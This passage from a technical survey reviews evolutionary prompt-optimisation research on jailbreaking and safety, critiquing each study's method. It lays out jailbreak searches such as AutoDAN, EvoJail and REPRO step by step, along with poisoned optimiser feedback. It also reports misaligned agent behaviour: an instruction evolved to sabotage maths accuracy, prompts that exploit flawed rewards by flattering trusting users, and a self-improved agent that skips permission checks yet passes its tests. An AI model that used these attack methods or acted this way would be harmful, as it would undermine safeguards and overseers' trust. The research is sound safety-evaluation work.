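$d'$ measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the criterion measures its general reluctance to refuse. As the paper's title indicates, system prompts mostly change the criterion. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2.9. If a prompt cut its refusals of harmful requests to 69% without changing $d'$, its refusals of harmless ones would fall to about 1%.

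If this is what happened in the DSPy experiment, the optimisers made the models more compliant with every kind of request, and a search that rewarded refusal would make the same models refuse harmless requests too. Shamsi and colleagues can't tell, because they asked no harmless questions. They also didn't run the obvious companion experiment, a search for safer prompts using the same optimisers, questions and judge. Without it, their paper supports only the attacking half of the claim that one tool serves both purposes.

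### GEPA with its reward reversed

In the paper that introduced GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues also used it in reverse, to find an instruction that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The instruction had to keep all the information needed for the task and couldn't contradict it, which ruled out telling the model to answer wrongly. GEPA evolved the instruction on problems from 2022 to 2024. On the 30 problems from 2025, with five attempts at each, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

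The evolved instruction was the original one with a few irrelevant facts about nature and geography mixed in. It made most responses end with the answer template's placeholder text instead of an answer, so GPT-5 Mini may have solved many of the problems without reporting the solutions. The experiment produced no harmful content, and it measures sabotage rather than jailbreaking. But it avoids two weaknesses of the DSPy study, because the test problems were new and responses were graded with an answer key instead of a judge.

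Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to improve privacy, which many people would count as a safety goal. On the PUPA benchmark, a system has to get help from an outside model without passing on the user's private details. GEPA raised the score from 80.8 to 91.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 78.6 to 94.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The paper thus shows the same optimiser working towards both harm and safety, although the tasks and models differ. A properly matched comparison would use the same set of harmful and harmless requests in both runs and change only the score being optimised.

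### Poisoned feedback

A developer who wants a helpful prompt can end up with a dangerous one if someone else influences the scores. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested this mainly with TextGrad, an optimiser in which a language model criticises a batch of answers and then rewrites the prompt. TextGrad refines a single prompt rather than a population. GPT-4.1 served as both target and optimiser. Each of the 50 optimisation steps used ten harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues measured attack success on 300 others. They reported the result from the worst step because a developer might stop at any of them.

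| Scores given to the optimiser | Attack success at start | At the worst step |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Helpfulness, plus fake scores inside the requests | 7% | 30% |
| Correctness, plus fake scores inside the requests | 8% | 56% |

Harmful requests alone did not turn the optimiser towards harm. After the first batch, it added safety instructions to the prompt, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the reward model behind the helpfulness scores also favoured safe answers, so they tried scores that depended less on safety. With correctness scores, attack success more than tripled, even though nobody had tampered with the feedback. A second reward model, built to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, led to a similar attack success rate of 24%.

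For the third row, Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the source of the scores, such as an outside rating service. The optimiser followed the scores and ignored the label. Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently, produced almost the same result. In the 2026 version of the paper, they added a run with GPT-5.1, where attack success rose from 1% to 24%.

The fake-score attack needs no access to the scoring system. The attacker is an ordinary customer whose requests end up in the data that the developer optimises on. They add text that looks like a rating to their requests, and the optimiser, which reads requests and ratings together, can confuse the two. Zhao and colleagues propose marking clearly where each request begins and ends. This lowered the worst-step success rate from 30% to 15% and returned the average helpfulness score to its level without the attack. That's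 a good result for a few extra tokens, but 15% is still twice the starting rate. They also suggest scoring with several independent metrics and investigating any disagreement between them, but they haven't tested this.

In most of these runs every training request was harmful, which is unrealistic for a product. In a more realistic run, only 10% of the requests came from HarmBench and most of the others were harmless. With the fake scores, attack success rose from 8% to 18%. The paper has no run with the same mixture and genuine scores, so it's unclear how much the fake scores contributed. Even with genuine scores, adding safety instructions would help an optimiser less when few training requests are harmful. Each experiment also ran only once, which makes a difference of this size less reliable than the jump to 54%.

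### Optimising for performance alone

The correctness result raises the possibility that optimisation weakens safety even when nobody intends harm. Several studies from the past year or so are relevant to this, though most used systems that change more than a prompt.

In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) searched over harnesses, the code that builds a model's prompts, routes its calls and reads its outputs. Their safety test uses requests that are dangerous only for some people, such as help buying alcohol when the user has hepatitis. Half of the score is for refusing, fully or partly, when the user is at risk, and half is for helping an ordinary user with the same request. A harness that always refuses scores 0.5, as does one that always helps. A search that rewarded only accuracy produced harnesses that scored 0.569, barely better than either. A search that rewarded accuracy, safety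 and low cost together reached 0.781. Ordinary prompt optimisers fell in between, with 0.669 for GEPA and 0.641 for MIPROv2.

This comparison is between different searches, so it doesn't establish whether optimising for accuracy removed existing safety or just never added any. The better result depended partly on a written safety guide available to the search, and the score dropped to 0.716 without it. Average accuracy on the seven ordinary tasks was higher with the three-part reward (0.539, against 0.478), so greater safety didn't require lower accuracy.

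*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares evolved and unevolved agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. It found that evolving an agent's workflow can make the agent less safe. Even an innocuous-looking ensemble step, which combines several answers, can have this effect. The reason may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a workflow draws three independent answers, each with a 40% chance of being a refusal (an invented figure), and chooses any attempt at the task over a refusal. The agent then refuses only when all three answers are refusals, which happens 6.4% of the time, even if no instruction in the workflow mentions safety.

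*SEABench* (2026) objects that this earlier work compares totals without tracing individual failures to specific changes, so chance or other causes could account for some of the failures. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked how safety declined over time in agents that store and reuse their past experience. Attack success rose sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, and no model returned to its initial safety level.

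An optimiser can also remove a safeguard because no test depends on it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks for permission before every protected action. To be more efficient, a revised version stores the answer and refreshes it only when the access token's version changes. The revised agent passes the full original test suite. But if it loses permission without the token's version changing, it carries on acting, whereas the old agent would have stopped.

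Studies of changes to a model's weights disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%, during 500 steps of unconstrained self-training in three model families. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives more reason to expect safety training to survive later training for helpfulness. It also found a close trade-off between safety and helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$), and training for both at once only moved the model to another point on the same line. This trade-off differs from Mukherjee and Tanjim's result, perhaps because code around a model can treat different users differently without changing how the model behaves in general.

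An advantage of prompts over weights here is that people can read them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users described mistaken or speculative beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had a history of trusting AI advice. GEPA's prompt told the model to check the user's history, confirm the beliefs of trusting users and correct sceptical ones. Across the three environments, most evolved prompts that caused frequent exploitation of the reward described the exploit in plain words. Models that exploited the reward at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit less reliably in their written reasoning.

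Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the lines that encouraged the exploit. This reduced exploitation and generally improved performance on the real task, though the remaining wording sometimes still encouraged the exploit indirectly. An evolved prompt may also fail to mention a bad habit that the model had from the start, because the model shows the habit without being prompted.

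GEPA never wrote a completely uninterpretable prompt in the reported tests, but the reversed run on AIME problems suggests that inspection is not a reliable way to catch harmful prompts. That run's instruction contained a normal request and some harmless trivia, yet it cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, which a reviewer would have had no reason to expect.

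## Experiments that evolve jailbreaks

Researchers were evolving jailbreaks well before anyone used GEPA or DSPy for this. The first searches, from 2023, mostly shuffled tokens, words and sentences and measured success crudely. By 2026, language models were writing the candidate prompts and grading the results, and one paper reported breaking all 36 models it tested. It is less clear how much of this success comes from evolution rather than from trying many good prompts.

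### The first searches, in 2023

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, looked for a single suffix that would work on any harmful request. Their candidates are strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, which start out random. The search sees only the text of the target's answers:

1. It appends each candidate to 50 harmful requests, drawn afresh every round from a training set.
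2. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, compares each answer with an agreeable opening phrase. The candidate's fitness is the average similarity.
3. The program picks parents by drawing two candidates at a time and taking the fitter one. Parents swap everything after a random point, and mutation replaces some tokens with random ones. The best fifth of the population survives unchanged.

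With 100 rounds and populations of 10, 20 or 30, the search takes 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 queries. On requests held back from the search, the suffixes succeeded about 95% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 98% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.6% and 16.3% without a suffix. The extra queries did not raise the success rate on Vicuna, where populations of 10 averaged 94.8% and populations of 30 averaged 94.7%.

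These figures measure only how often a reply contained a set phrase and none of a few stock refusals. Lapid and colleagues had set the models up to begin with that phrase if they could answer and with a different one if they couldn't. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for help poisoning a water supply, and the answer counted as a success describes how to bait agricultural pests. The suffixes are gibberish, like GCG's, so the same filters might catch them.

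AutoDAN avoids the gibberish by starting from a readable jailbreak. Liu and colleagues call its algorithm hierarchical because it searches over words and over sentences in turn. At the word level, the program gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it and averages this with the word's score from the previous round. The highest-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. At the sentence level, the best prompts survive unchanged, and prompt $i$ becomes a parent with probability

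$$\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

where $S_i$ is its fitness. Since $S_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the target begins with the agreeable phrase, $e^{S_i}$ is that probability itself, and the rule is the same roulette wheel that EvoPrompt uses. Parents then exchange sentences at several points, and a language model rewrites some of the offspring.

AutoDAN evolved a separate jailbreak prompt for each of 520 requests. It succeeded on 97.7% of them against Vicuna-7B and 60.8% against Llama 2 7B, while the hand-written jailbreak it started from succeeded on 34.2% and 2.3%. These figures count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. When a GPT model checked whether the answers addressed the request, AutoDAN's rates were 91.7% on Vicuna and 65.6% on Llama 2. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 72.9% of the time, but those evolved on Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only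 6.4% of the time.

Both targets are small models from 2023, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. They also depended on the set-up. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 without a system prompt and mention that the genetic algorithm did poorly when the model had a robust one. On another benchmark, HarmBench, AutoDAN's published success rate against Llama 2 7B is 0.5%.

### Better measures of success

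AutoDAN's fitness function rewards an agreeable first line, regardless of what follows. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the target's whole answer with a reference answer that fulfils the harmful request, again using an embedding model. After each round, one classifier checks whether the target's answer to the best candidate prompt complies with the request, and another checks whether the content is harmful. The search ends when both conditions hold. Fixed rules create new candidates by altering characters, words or sentence structure, without crossover.

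With at most five rounds of ten candidates, the search succeeded on 98% of requests against Gemma 2 9B, 88% against Qwen2.5 7B, 59% against DeepSeek-V3 and 55% against a company's private model. Cheng and colleagues also ran AutoDAN, which reached 11%, 27%, 17% and 45% on the same models, in that order. The comparison may be flawed, because a prompt should do best on the request it was evolved for, yet on Qwen, AutoDAN's prompts succeeded on only 27% of those requests and on 63% of others.

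Cheng and colleagues then simplified one component at a time. Limiting mutation to synonyms made little difference, with success rates still between 56% and 98%. Replacing the fitness function with one like AutoDAN's cut success on Gemma from 98% to 6%. Replacing the two classifiers with a check for refusal phrases cut success on Qwen from 88% to 2%. If the final count still used the classifiers, as the paper implies, the phrase check probably ended many runs too early by accepting answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. The classifiers would then have helped by keeping the search going, without making any single prompt stronger.

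A judge can also supply the fitness directly. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, as the earlier system Rainbow Teaming did. A small language model judges whether each answer is a refusal, whether it is harmful and whether it is relevant. A refusal scores 0, a relevant but harmless answer 0.3, a harmful but irrelevant answer 0.7, and a harmful and relevant answer 1. The intermediate scores are useful because a search can't choose between candidates that all score 0. However, the study counts any score of at least 0.7 as a success, including harmful answers that don't address the request.

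### Attacks designed by a language model

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Jailbreaks*, evolved small programs as well as text. Their method, EvoJail, searches for ways to scramble a request so that the target model can restore it but doesn't refuse it. Each candidate has a description of the idea, a function that scrambles a sentence, a function that restores it, and a prompt template drawn at random from a fixed set. Random edits would usually break the code, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3, makes every change. It receives one parent for mutation or two for crossover, with a note on whether each parent did better or worse than its own parents. EvoJail then runs both functions to check that one undoes the other, and sends faulty pairs back to DeepSeek-V3 for repair.

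EvoJail has two objectives. It maximises the success rate and minimises the perplexity of the target's answer, a measure of how improbable the text looks to another language model. Hong and colleagues summarise the resulting Pareto front by its hypervolume. If both objectives are scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst, a candidate with failure rate $u$ and perplexity $v$ dominates a rectangle with area

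$$(1-u)(1-v).$$

For example, $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.3$ give 0.56. The hypervolume is the total area that the candidates on the front dominate together, so it isn't a success rate.

EvoJail had the highest hypervolume in 15 of 18 comparisons with six existing methods, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. In the other three, all on GPT-4.1 nano, the only closed model, the same hand-designed method scored higher. That method also did better on new requests to GPT-4.1 nano, scoring 0.688 to EvoJail's 0.676 on one benchmark and 0.610 to 0.549 on another. On Llama 2, EvoJail scored far higher than every other method, with 0.762 against 0.340 for the next best on one of these benchmarks.

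For the new requests, Hong and colleagues combined several evolved strategies and counted the best result for each request. On Llama 2, EvoJail needed at least 14 strategies to beat one older method on both objectives. A larger set gets more chances at each request, so some of EvoJail's lead may come from the number of attempts. The grading is also weak because DeepSeek-V3 both designs the attacks and judges them, and low perplexity shows only that an answer is fluent. In one answer that the paper presents as a success, several steps are only advice to choose the most effective method and monitor the outcome.

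### REPRO's results on 36 models

*REPRO*, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, puts most of these ideas into one system. It handles one harmful request at a time and needs only text from the target:

1. A small language model rewrites a seed prompt into a population of 24. If earlier runs have left a cache of successful attacks, up to eight of the 24 come from there.
2. The target answers each candidate, and a judge marks the answer as compliance or refusal. The search ends as soon as the judge accepts an answer.
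3. If every candidate fails, the small model classifies the refusals, and the program picks rewriting strategies from a library. It prefers strategies that have worked before, that suit the type of refusal or that it has rarely tried. Its estimate of a strategy's success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1 and grow with successes and failures.
4. The small model rewrites the best candidates with the chosen strategies. For crossover, it reads two or three parents, works out what is effective in each and writes prompts that combine these features.
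5. It reviews the new prompts and drops the weak ones before they cost a query. The three best old candidates stay in the population, and 21 new ones join them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report a 100% success rate for all 36 models, which belong to 11 families and range from small open models to commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano. The main test used 50 requests per model. They kept query counts for 211 requests across five targets, with a median of 24 and a maximum of 5,589.

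Alotaibi and Ahmed also evolved single prompts to cover all 50 requests, and reached 100% on the three models they tried after 26 to 193 rounds. By the paper's formula, the longest search took up to 174,000 queries, in the same range as Open Sesame's. Unlike Lapid and colleagues, who tested their suffixes on new requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same 50 for the search and the test, so it isn't known whether their prompts work on other requests.

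#### How to read the 100%

The search has no fixed budget. A run continues until the judge accepts an answer or the program runs out of restarts, so a success rate of 100% means that every search ended in an acceptance. Dong and colleagues distinguish fixed-budget tests, which compare results after the same amount of search, from fixed-target tests, which measure how much search it takes to reach a given result. REPRO's figures are closer to fixed-target results, so the number of queries is a better measure of a model's resistance than the success rate.

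The same judge decides when the search ends and produces the reported score. If it wrongly accepts an answer, the program records a success and never returns to that request. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this and say that the most valuable addition to their work would be an independent judge that regrades the results afterwards. In one of the two checks they offer for now, they regraded the successful attacks using two benchmarks' written grading instructions, and every attack still passed, but they didn't use the benchmarks' own graders.

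In the other check, GPT-4 and a Mistral model regraded 365 answers. According to the paper's text, REPRO's judge, Qwen3-8B, was the strictest of the three, so a different judge would have raised the success rates. The paper's table shows the opposite: Qwen3-8B accepted 237 answers as successful attacks, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. The table's success and failure labels are probably not swapped, because the sample was designed to contain about 70% successes, and Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate is 65% with the labels as printed but would be 35% if they were swapped. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 answers that Qwen3-8B accepted, or 23%. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but with a disagreement this large, a reported success rate of exactly 100% could include many false successes.

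Comparisons with other attacks are even weaker. Alotaibi and Ahmed copied the rivals' figures from earlier papers, which used different judges, model versions and query budgets. PAIR, for example, uses roughly 20 queries per request. They also report that REPRO's median number of queries is about 417 times lower than a random-search attack's, but they calculated this by dividing the other attack's maximum of 10,000 queries by REPRO's median of 24, whereas the ratio of the two maximums is 1.8.

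The 36 results aren't independent either, since the cache and the strategy library carry over from one target to the next. The library grew from 37 to 58 strategies, so models tested later were attacked with more strategies. Most of the models are also out of date, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and even the newest, such as Grok 4.1, date from 2025. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the models through their standard interfaces and didn't test products with additional filters.

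### Whether evolution does better than sampling

For most requests, REPRO's evolutionary loop never ran because the starting population had already succeeded. The starting population uses 24 queries (16 in a few older runs) and each further round uses 21, so a median of 24 queries means that more than half of the requests needed no further rounds.

| Target and benchmark | Requests | Median queries | Mean queries | Maximum |
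|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench | 90 | 24 | 62 | 861 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 27 | 24 | 231 | 5,589 |
| Grok 3 Mini, AdvBench | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, AdvBench | 24 | 24 | 49 | 465 |
| GPT-4o-mini, JailbreakBench | 50 | 66 | 411 | 2,103 |

A starting population doesn't have to be very good to achieve this. If each candidate has a 3% chance of success, at least one of 24 independent candidates will succeed about half the time. The cache also helped. The JailbreakBench row is probably from an experiment in which Alotaibi and Ahmed switched the cache off, since both have the same number of requests and the same limit of 100 rounds. The median request there needed two rounds beyond the starting population, though harder requests may also have contributed to the difference.

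In such a search, every candidate has a success score of zero until the judge accepts an answer. Until then, selection depends on secondary signals: a small bonus for answers that came close, the length of the prompt and the number of suspicious words in it. If these signals don't predict success, choosing parents by fitness is no better than choosing them at random. AutoDAN avoids this problem because its fitness measures the probability of an agreeable opening, which can rise gradually while the model is still refusing.

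#### Removing parts of the search

The experiment with the cache switched off gives the best available evidence on what REPRO's components contribute. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed one component at a time and ran each version on 50 JailbreakBench requests for up to 100 rounds.

| Version | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
| Without classification of refusals | 100% | 94% |
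| Without crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| Without keeping the best candidates | 90% | 94% |

Losing crossover or the learned choice of strategy cost between 8 and 12 points. No comparison between the full system and a reduced version was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and none could have been. The test looks only at requests where two versions had different outcomes, and there were at most six of these per comparison. Even if all six favour the full system, the p-value is

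$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031,$$

while the corrected threshold was 0.0125. A joint test of all five versions did find a difference on GPT-4o-mini ($p = 0.002$), though not on Llama ($p = 0.30$). But each version ran only once, with a single random seed.

The experiment also lacks a version without evolution, in which the small model keeps writing new variations of the seed. Such a version could do well. If every variation had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 2,103 variations, the experiment's query limit per request, would succeed 88% of the time, about as often as the weakest of the reduced versions. This is only a rough guide because real requests differ in difficulty, but a ten-point gain over a reduced version of the same search doesn't establish a gain over plain sampling.

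Liu and colleagues built AutoDAN up in stages. Against Llama 2, a plain genetic search that started from a simple instruction and mutated it by swapping synonyms succeeded on 27% of requests. Starting from the hand-written jailbreak raised this to 42%, then using a language model for mutation raised it to 56%, and adding the hierarchical algorithm raised it to 61%. The better starting prompt and mutation method together added about 29 points, while the hierarchical algorithm added 5. The hand-written jailbreak succeeded on only 2% of requests by itself, so searching from it helped a lot. Without a random-sampling control, we can't tell how much of that help came from selection and how much from having many tries.

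*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, isolates the effect of the building blocks more cleanly. Its search assembles prompts from a pool of phrases, groups of tokens and other building blocks, without using gradients or help from a language model. The search promotes groups of tokens that repeatedly score well against Llama 3 8B by adding them to the pool as new building blocks. Six experiments differed only in the pool. A hand-picked pool of 5,000 tokens led to 40 promotions, while a random pool of the same size led to none. Promotions aren't the same as successful jailbreaks, but the result suggests that selection achieves little when the pool contains nothing useful.

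#### Comparisons with equal budgets

Repeated sampling can be a strong attack on its own. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that one way of re-encoding requests succeeded 4.7% of the time in a single attempt and 67% when combined with best-of-N search, which tries random variations until one works. These variations don't build on earlier successes, so a similar rise in an evolutionary method's success rate from its first attempt to its last would not by itself show that evolution helped.

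A fair test would give both approaches the same target, judge and number of queries, but researchers rarely do this. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search used a median of 720 evaluations per request, while a model that rewrote its own prompts used 24. The paper rightly concludes that the smaller budget may explain why the rewriting model did worse in some cases, but can't explain why it did better in others. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) allows every method at most 30 calls to the target per request, but it doesn't count calls to the attacking model or the judge, so one method can still use far more computation than another.

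*Learning to Inject* (2026) has the closest thing to a matched test of evolutionary search, on prompt injection. It compares a reinforcement-learning attack with a reimplementation of the evolutionary attack by Nasr and colleagues. Both used the same small model to write attacks, the same model to assess them and 260 queries. Evolutionary search was competitive on two small open models, with success rates of 40% and 35%, but on GPT-5-nano it reached only 13.9%, against 36.6% for reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues had used 800 queries and a much stronger model for mutation. A weak attack-writing model probably hurts evolutionary search more, because reinforcement learning trains that model during the search and evolutionary search does not. The comparison also has no random-sampling condition.

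Results from other kinds of search suggest what such a condition might show. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) keeps the prompt fixed and searches the model's possible answers. With the same amount of computation, guided search found harmful answers in 95.3% of cases on Vicuna, and random sampling found them in 91.4%. On Llama 2, where such answers are rare, the figures were 7.0% and 3.9%. Guidance made a much larger relative difference on the harder target, which fits REPRO's pattern of jailbreaks succeeding immediately on easy requests and needing many rounds on a minority.

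Outside safety research, there are mixed results on whether evolution itself helps. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to speed up the training of a small language model. From the second round onwards, evolutionary search, which built on earlier proposals, did better than independently sampling the same number of proposals. *EvoFlux* (2026) evolves plans for using software tools. It found almost no difference between evolution, which scored 3.94 on average, and the best of an equal number of random picks, which scored 3.91. But the random picks came from the pool of candidates that evolution had produced, so they already had most of its improvements.

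## Experiments that evolve defensive and aligned instructions

Defensive Prompt Patch (2024) protects two small models that are now out of date. It is still a useful test of whether a jailbreak algorithm can serve for defence, because Xiong and colleagues published the best defensive prompts they found and attacked the defended models. Later searches have optimised edits to the user's message, general rules for model behaviour, and safety and task accuracy together.

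### Defensive Prompt Patch

Xiong and colleagues define the fitness of a patch $d$, the text attached to every user message, as

$$S(d) = \alpha \log P(s \mid u, d) + \beta \log P(h \mid b, d).$$

Here $u$ is a harmful request, $s$ is a refusal recorded in advance, $b$ is a harmless question, and $h$ is its normal answer. The first term rewards refusals and the second rewards normal answers. The search used 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, with refusals by Llama 2, and 100 harmless questions with their answers.

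The weights are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ for Llama 2 7B, and $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ for Mistral 7B, which had weaker safety training. Suppose a new wording raises the log-probability of the refusal by 20 and lowers that of the normal answer by 5 (invented numbers). With the Llama weights, the score falls by 30 and the search would drop the wording. With the Mistral weights, the score rises by 195 and the search would keep it.

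The search swaps synonyms and sentences as AutoDAN does, and GPT-4 occasionally revises the candidates. Each candidate patch is scored on one harmful request and one harmless question. After 100 rounds, the search moves to the next pair, keeping its current population, and at the end it returns the best patch. Scoring on only two prompts at a time takes little compute but is noisy, so a patch that happens to suit the latest pair can displace a better one.

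Xiong and colleagues compared the patch with two hand-written defences. Self-Reminder is a sentence telling the model to be responsible, and Goal Prioritization is a long instruction, with examples, to put safety before helpfulness. On Llama 2, they also tested RPO, the gradient-optimised suffix from the earlier minimax experiment. The static tests used attacks prepared on the undefended model, while the adaptive tests ran the attacks with the defence in place. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary requests for which an automatic judge preferred the tested model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

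| Model and defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, none | 51.5% | – | 81.4 |
| Llama 2, Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 24.1% | 64.8 |
| Llama 2, Goal Prioritization | 10.0% | 34.6% | 34.3 |
| Llama 2, RPO | 16.8% | 52.6% | 79.2 |
| Llama 2, evolved patch | 3.8% | 15.9% | 83.0 |
| Mistral, none | 98.5% | – | 90.3 |
| Mistral, Self-Reminder | 48.2% | 79.6% | 88.8 |
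| Mistral, Goal Prioritization | 22.2% | 62.7% | 56.6 |
| Mistral, evolved patch | 2.0% | 46.9% | 75.1 |

The static and adaptive averages are hard to compare because they cover different sets of attacks. On the three attacks included in both Llama tests, success against the patch rose from 4.7% in the static test to 13.0% in the adaptive one. On the five included in both Mistral tests, it rose from 2.4% to 50.7%. PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the jailbreak after each reply, did best against the Mistral patch, at about 84% each. The patches still made attacks harder. GCG, the gradient attack, succeeded 55% of the time against Llama 2 without a defence and 12% of the time when it optimised against the patch.

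These figures are somewhat doubtful because of how Xiong and colleagues counted successes. For most attacks, they searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. One of these phrases is "I'm sorry", and the evolved Mistral patch tells the model to start certain replies with those words. An answer that apologised and then helped would count as a refusal, so the 2.0% may be too low. The test can also overstate how often attacks succeed against an undefended model. Requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, "succeeded" against undefended Llama 2 99% of the time. A model that small probably failed to decode many of them and gave irrelevant replies.

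### What the winning patches contain

The winning patch for Llama 2 is "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." The one for Mistral is an instruction to apologize if the query "relates to defective components". Neither mentions harm, safety or the law. Xiong and colleagues consider both relevant to alignment. They support their claim of interpretability with perplexity scores, which are 57 for the Llama patch and 8,781 for RPO's gibberish. But a developer who found the Llama patch in a product's code would take it for a request to be helpful and might well delete it.

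The odd wording probably comes from the mutations. Each synonym swap can shift the meaning slightly, and the fitness function doesn't correct the drift as long as the right answers stay likely. "Defective components" may have started, many swaps earlier, as a phrase about harmful content. By contrast, the prompts that Biddulph and Carroll evolved with GEPA mostly described their purpose, probably because reflecting on failures, unlike swapping synonyms, tends to put the reasons into the text.

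Other results in the paper suggest that a patch's wording matters less than its position. Xiong and colleagues evolved patches for Llama 2 from three prototypes and tried each prototype both before and after the user's message. When GCG was optimised against the patches placed after the message, it succeeded 12%, 19% and 15% of the time. Against those placed before it, GCG succeeded 58%, 54% and 59% of the time, no better than having no defence. Of the patches placed after the message, the second tells the model to ignore harmful instructions and the third reminds it to avoid harmful content, while the first never mentions safety. Over all four adaptive attacks, the first did slightly better than the other two, with a success rate for the attacks of 15.9%, compared with 16.8% and 23.9%.

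Perhaps any readable sentence between the attack and the answer hinders the attack. Position can't be the whole explanation, because RPO's suffix also comes after the message and adaptive GCG beat it 92% of the time. A good control would have been an ordinary sentence on an unrelated subject in the same position, but the paper doesn't include one.

The third patch also allows a rough comparison between evolution and human writing. It differs from the human-written Self-Reminder by only a few words, so the search probably started there. Evolution reduced the success rate of the old, static attacks from 6.3% to 2.5% and raised the win rate from 64.8 to 70.7, but the success rate of new, adaptive attacks hardly changed (24.1% before, 23.9% after).

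Even the best patch's slightly higher win rate may only reflect longer answers, which a patch that asks for thoroughness could produce. Longer answers tend to win. Undefended Llama 2, for example, scored 70.8 with a length of 300 and 81.4 with a length of 1,000.

### Optimising accuracy and safety together

Many developers start with a task and want a prompt that does it well without creating a safety problem. Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Safest*, evolved prompts for six such tasks, including sentiment classification and logic puzzles. They ranked the prompts by

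$$w_1 K(p) + w_2 S(p),$$

where $K$ is accuracy on the task, $S$ is the share of harmful questions that get a safe response according to a judge model, and the weights add up to 1. The search begins with 50 rewrites of a simple prompt. A language model then reads the cases where a prompt did badly on one objective, suggests an improvement and rewrites the prompt. This continues until the gain falls below 0.01, when the search turns to the other objective. Crossover follows, and the developer gets the five best prompts to choose from. A full run takes about 12,000 model calls.

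Between these steps, the search keeps any prompt that is the safest among those with practically the same accuracy, or the most accurate among those with practically the same safety. This rule is looser than keeping only the Pareto front. For example, the search can keep a prompt with an accuracy of 0.70 and a safety score of 0.50 even though another prompt is better on both, at 0.72 and 0.90, if no prompt with an accuracy of 0.70 is safer.

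Finishing one objective before starting the other seems to matter on some tasks. In animal classification, the candidate pool's average safety score was 0.785 with this method and 0.046 when the search switched objectives after every step. In sentiment classification, the two schedules gave the same results.

The clearest conflict between accuracy and safety appeared on a task about spelling:

| Search | Accuracy | Safety |
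|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo (accuracy only) | 0.72 | 0.407 |
| Promptbreeder (accuracy only) | 0.71 | 0.630 |
| Survival of the Safest, first choice | 0.61 | 0.933 |
| Survival of the Safest, fourth choice | 0.69 | 0.800 |

The fourth choice seems better for many products, since its safety score is nearly twice PhaseEvo's and its accuracy is three points lower. With only about 50 test examples per task, even the difference between 0.61 and 0.72 could be chance, but the differences in safety are too large for that. Accuracy and safety conflicted little on the other two tasks. Promptbreeder didn't optimize for safety, yet its safety score was 1.000 on sentiment and 0.960 on animals.

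Those high scores may have little to do with safety in the usual sense. A prompt for sentiment classification makes the model answer with a label, and a reply of "negative" to a harmful question contains nothing the judge would mark as harmful. The harmful questions also contained no jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the prompts would resist an attacker.

The safety advice in the evolved prompts came partly from the researchers, who recommended a detailed task description, a demand for respectful answers, and guardrails on the format in their instructions to the feedback model. So a prompt evolved only for safety, on a task about the colours of objects, includes the instruction to "treat all objects and colors equally and with respect".

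### Evolving edits to the user's message

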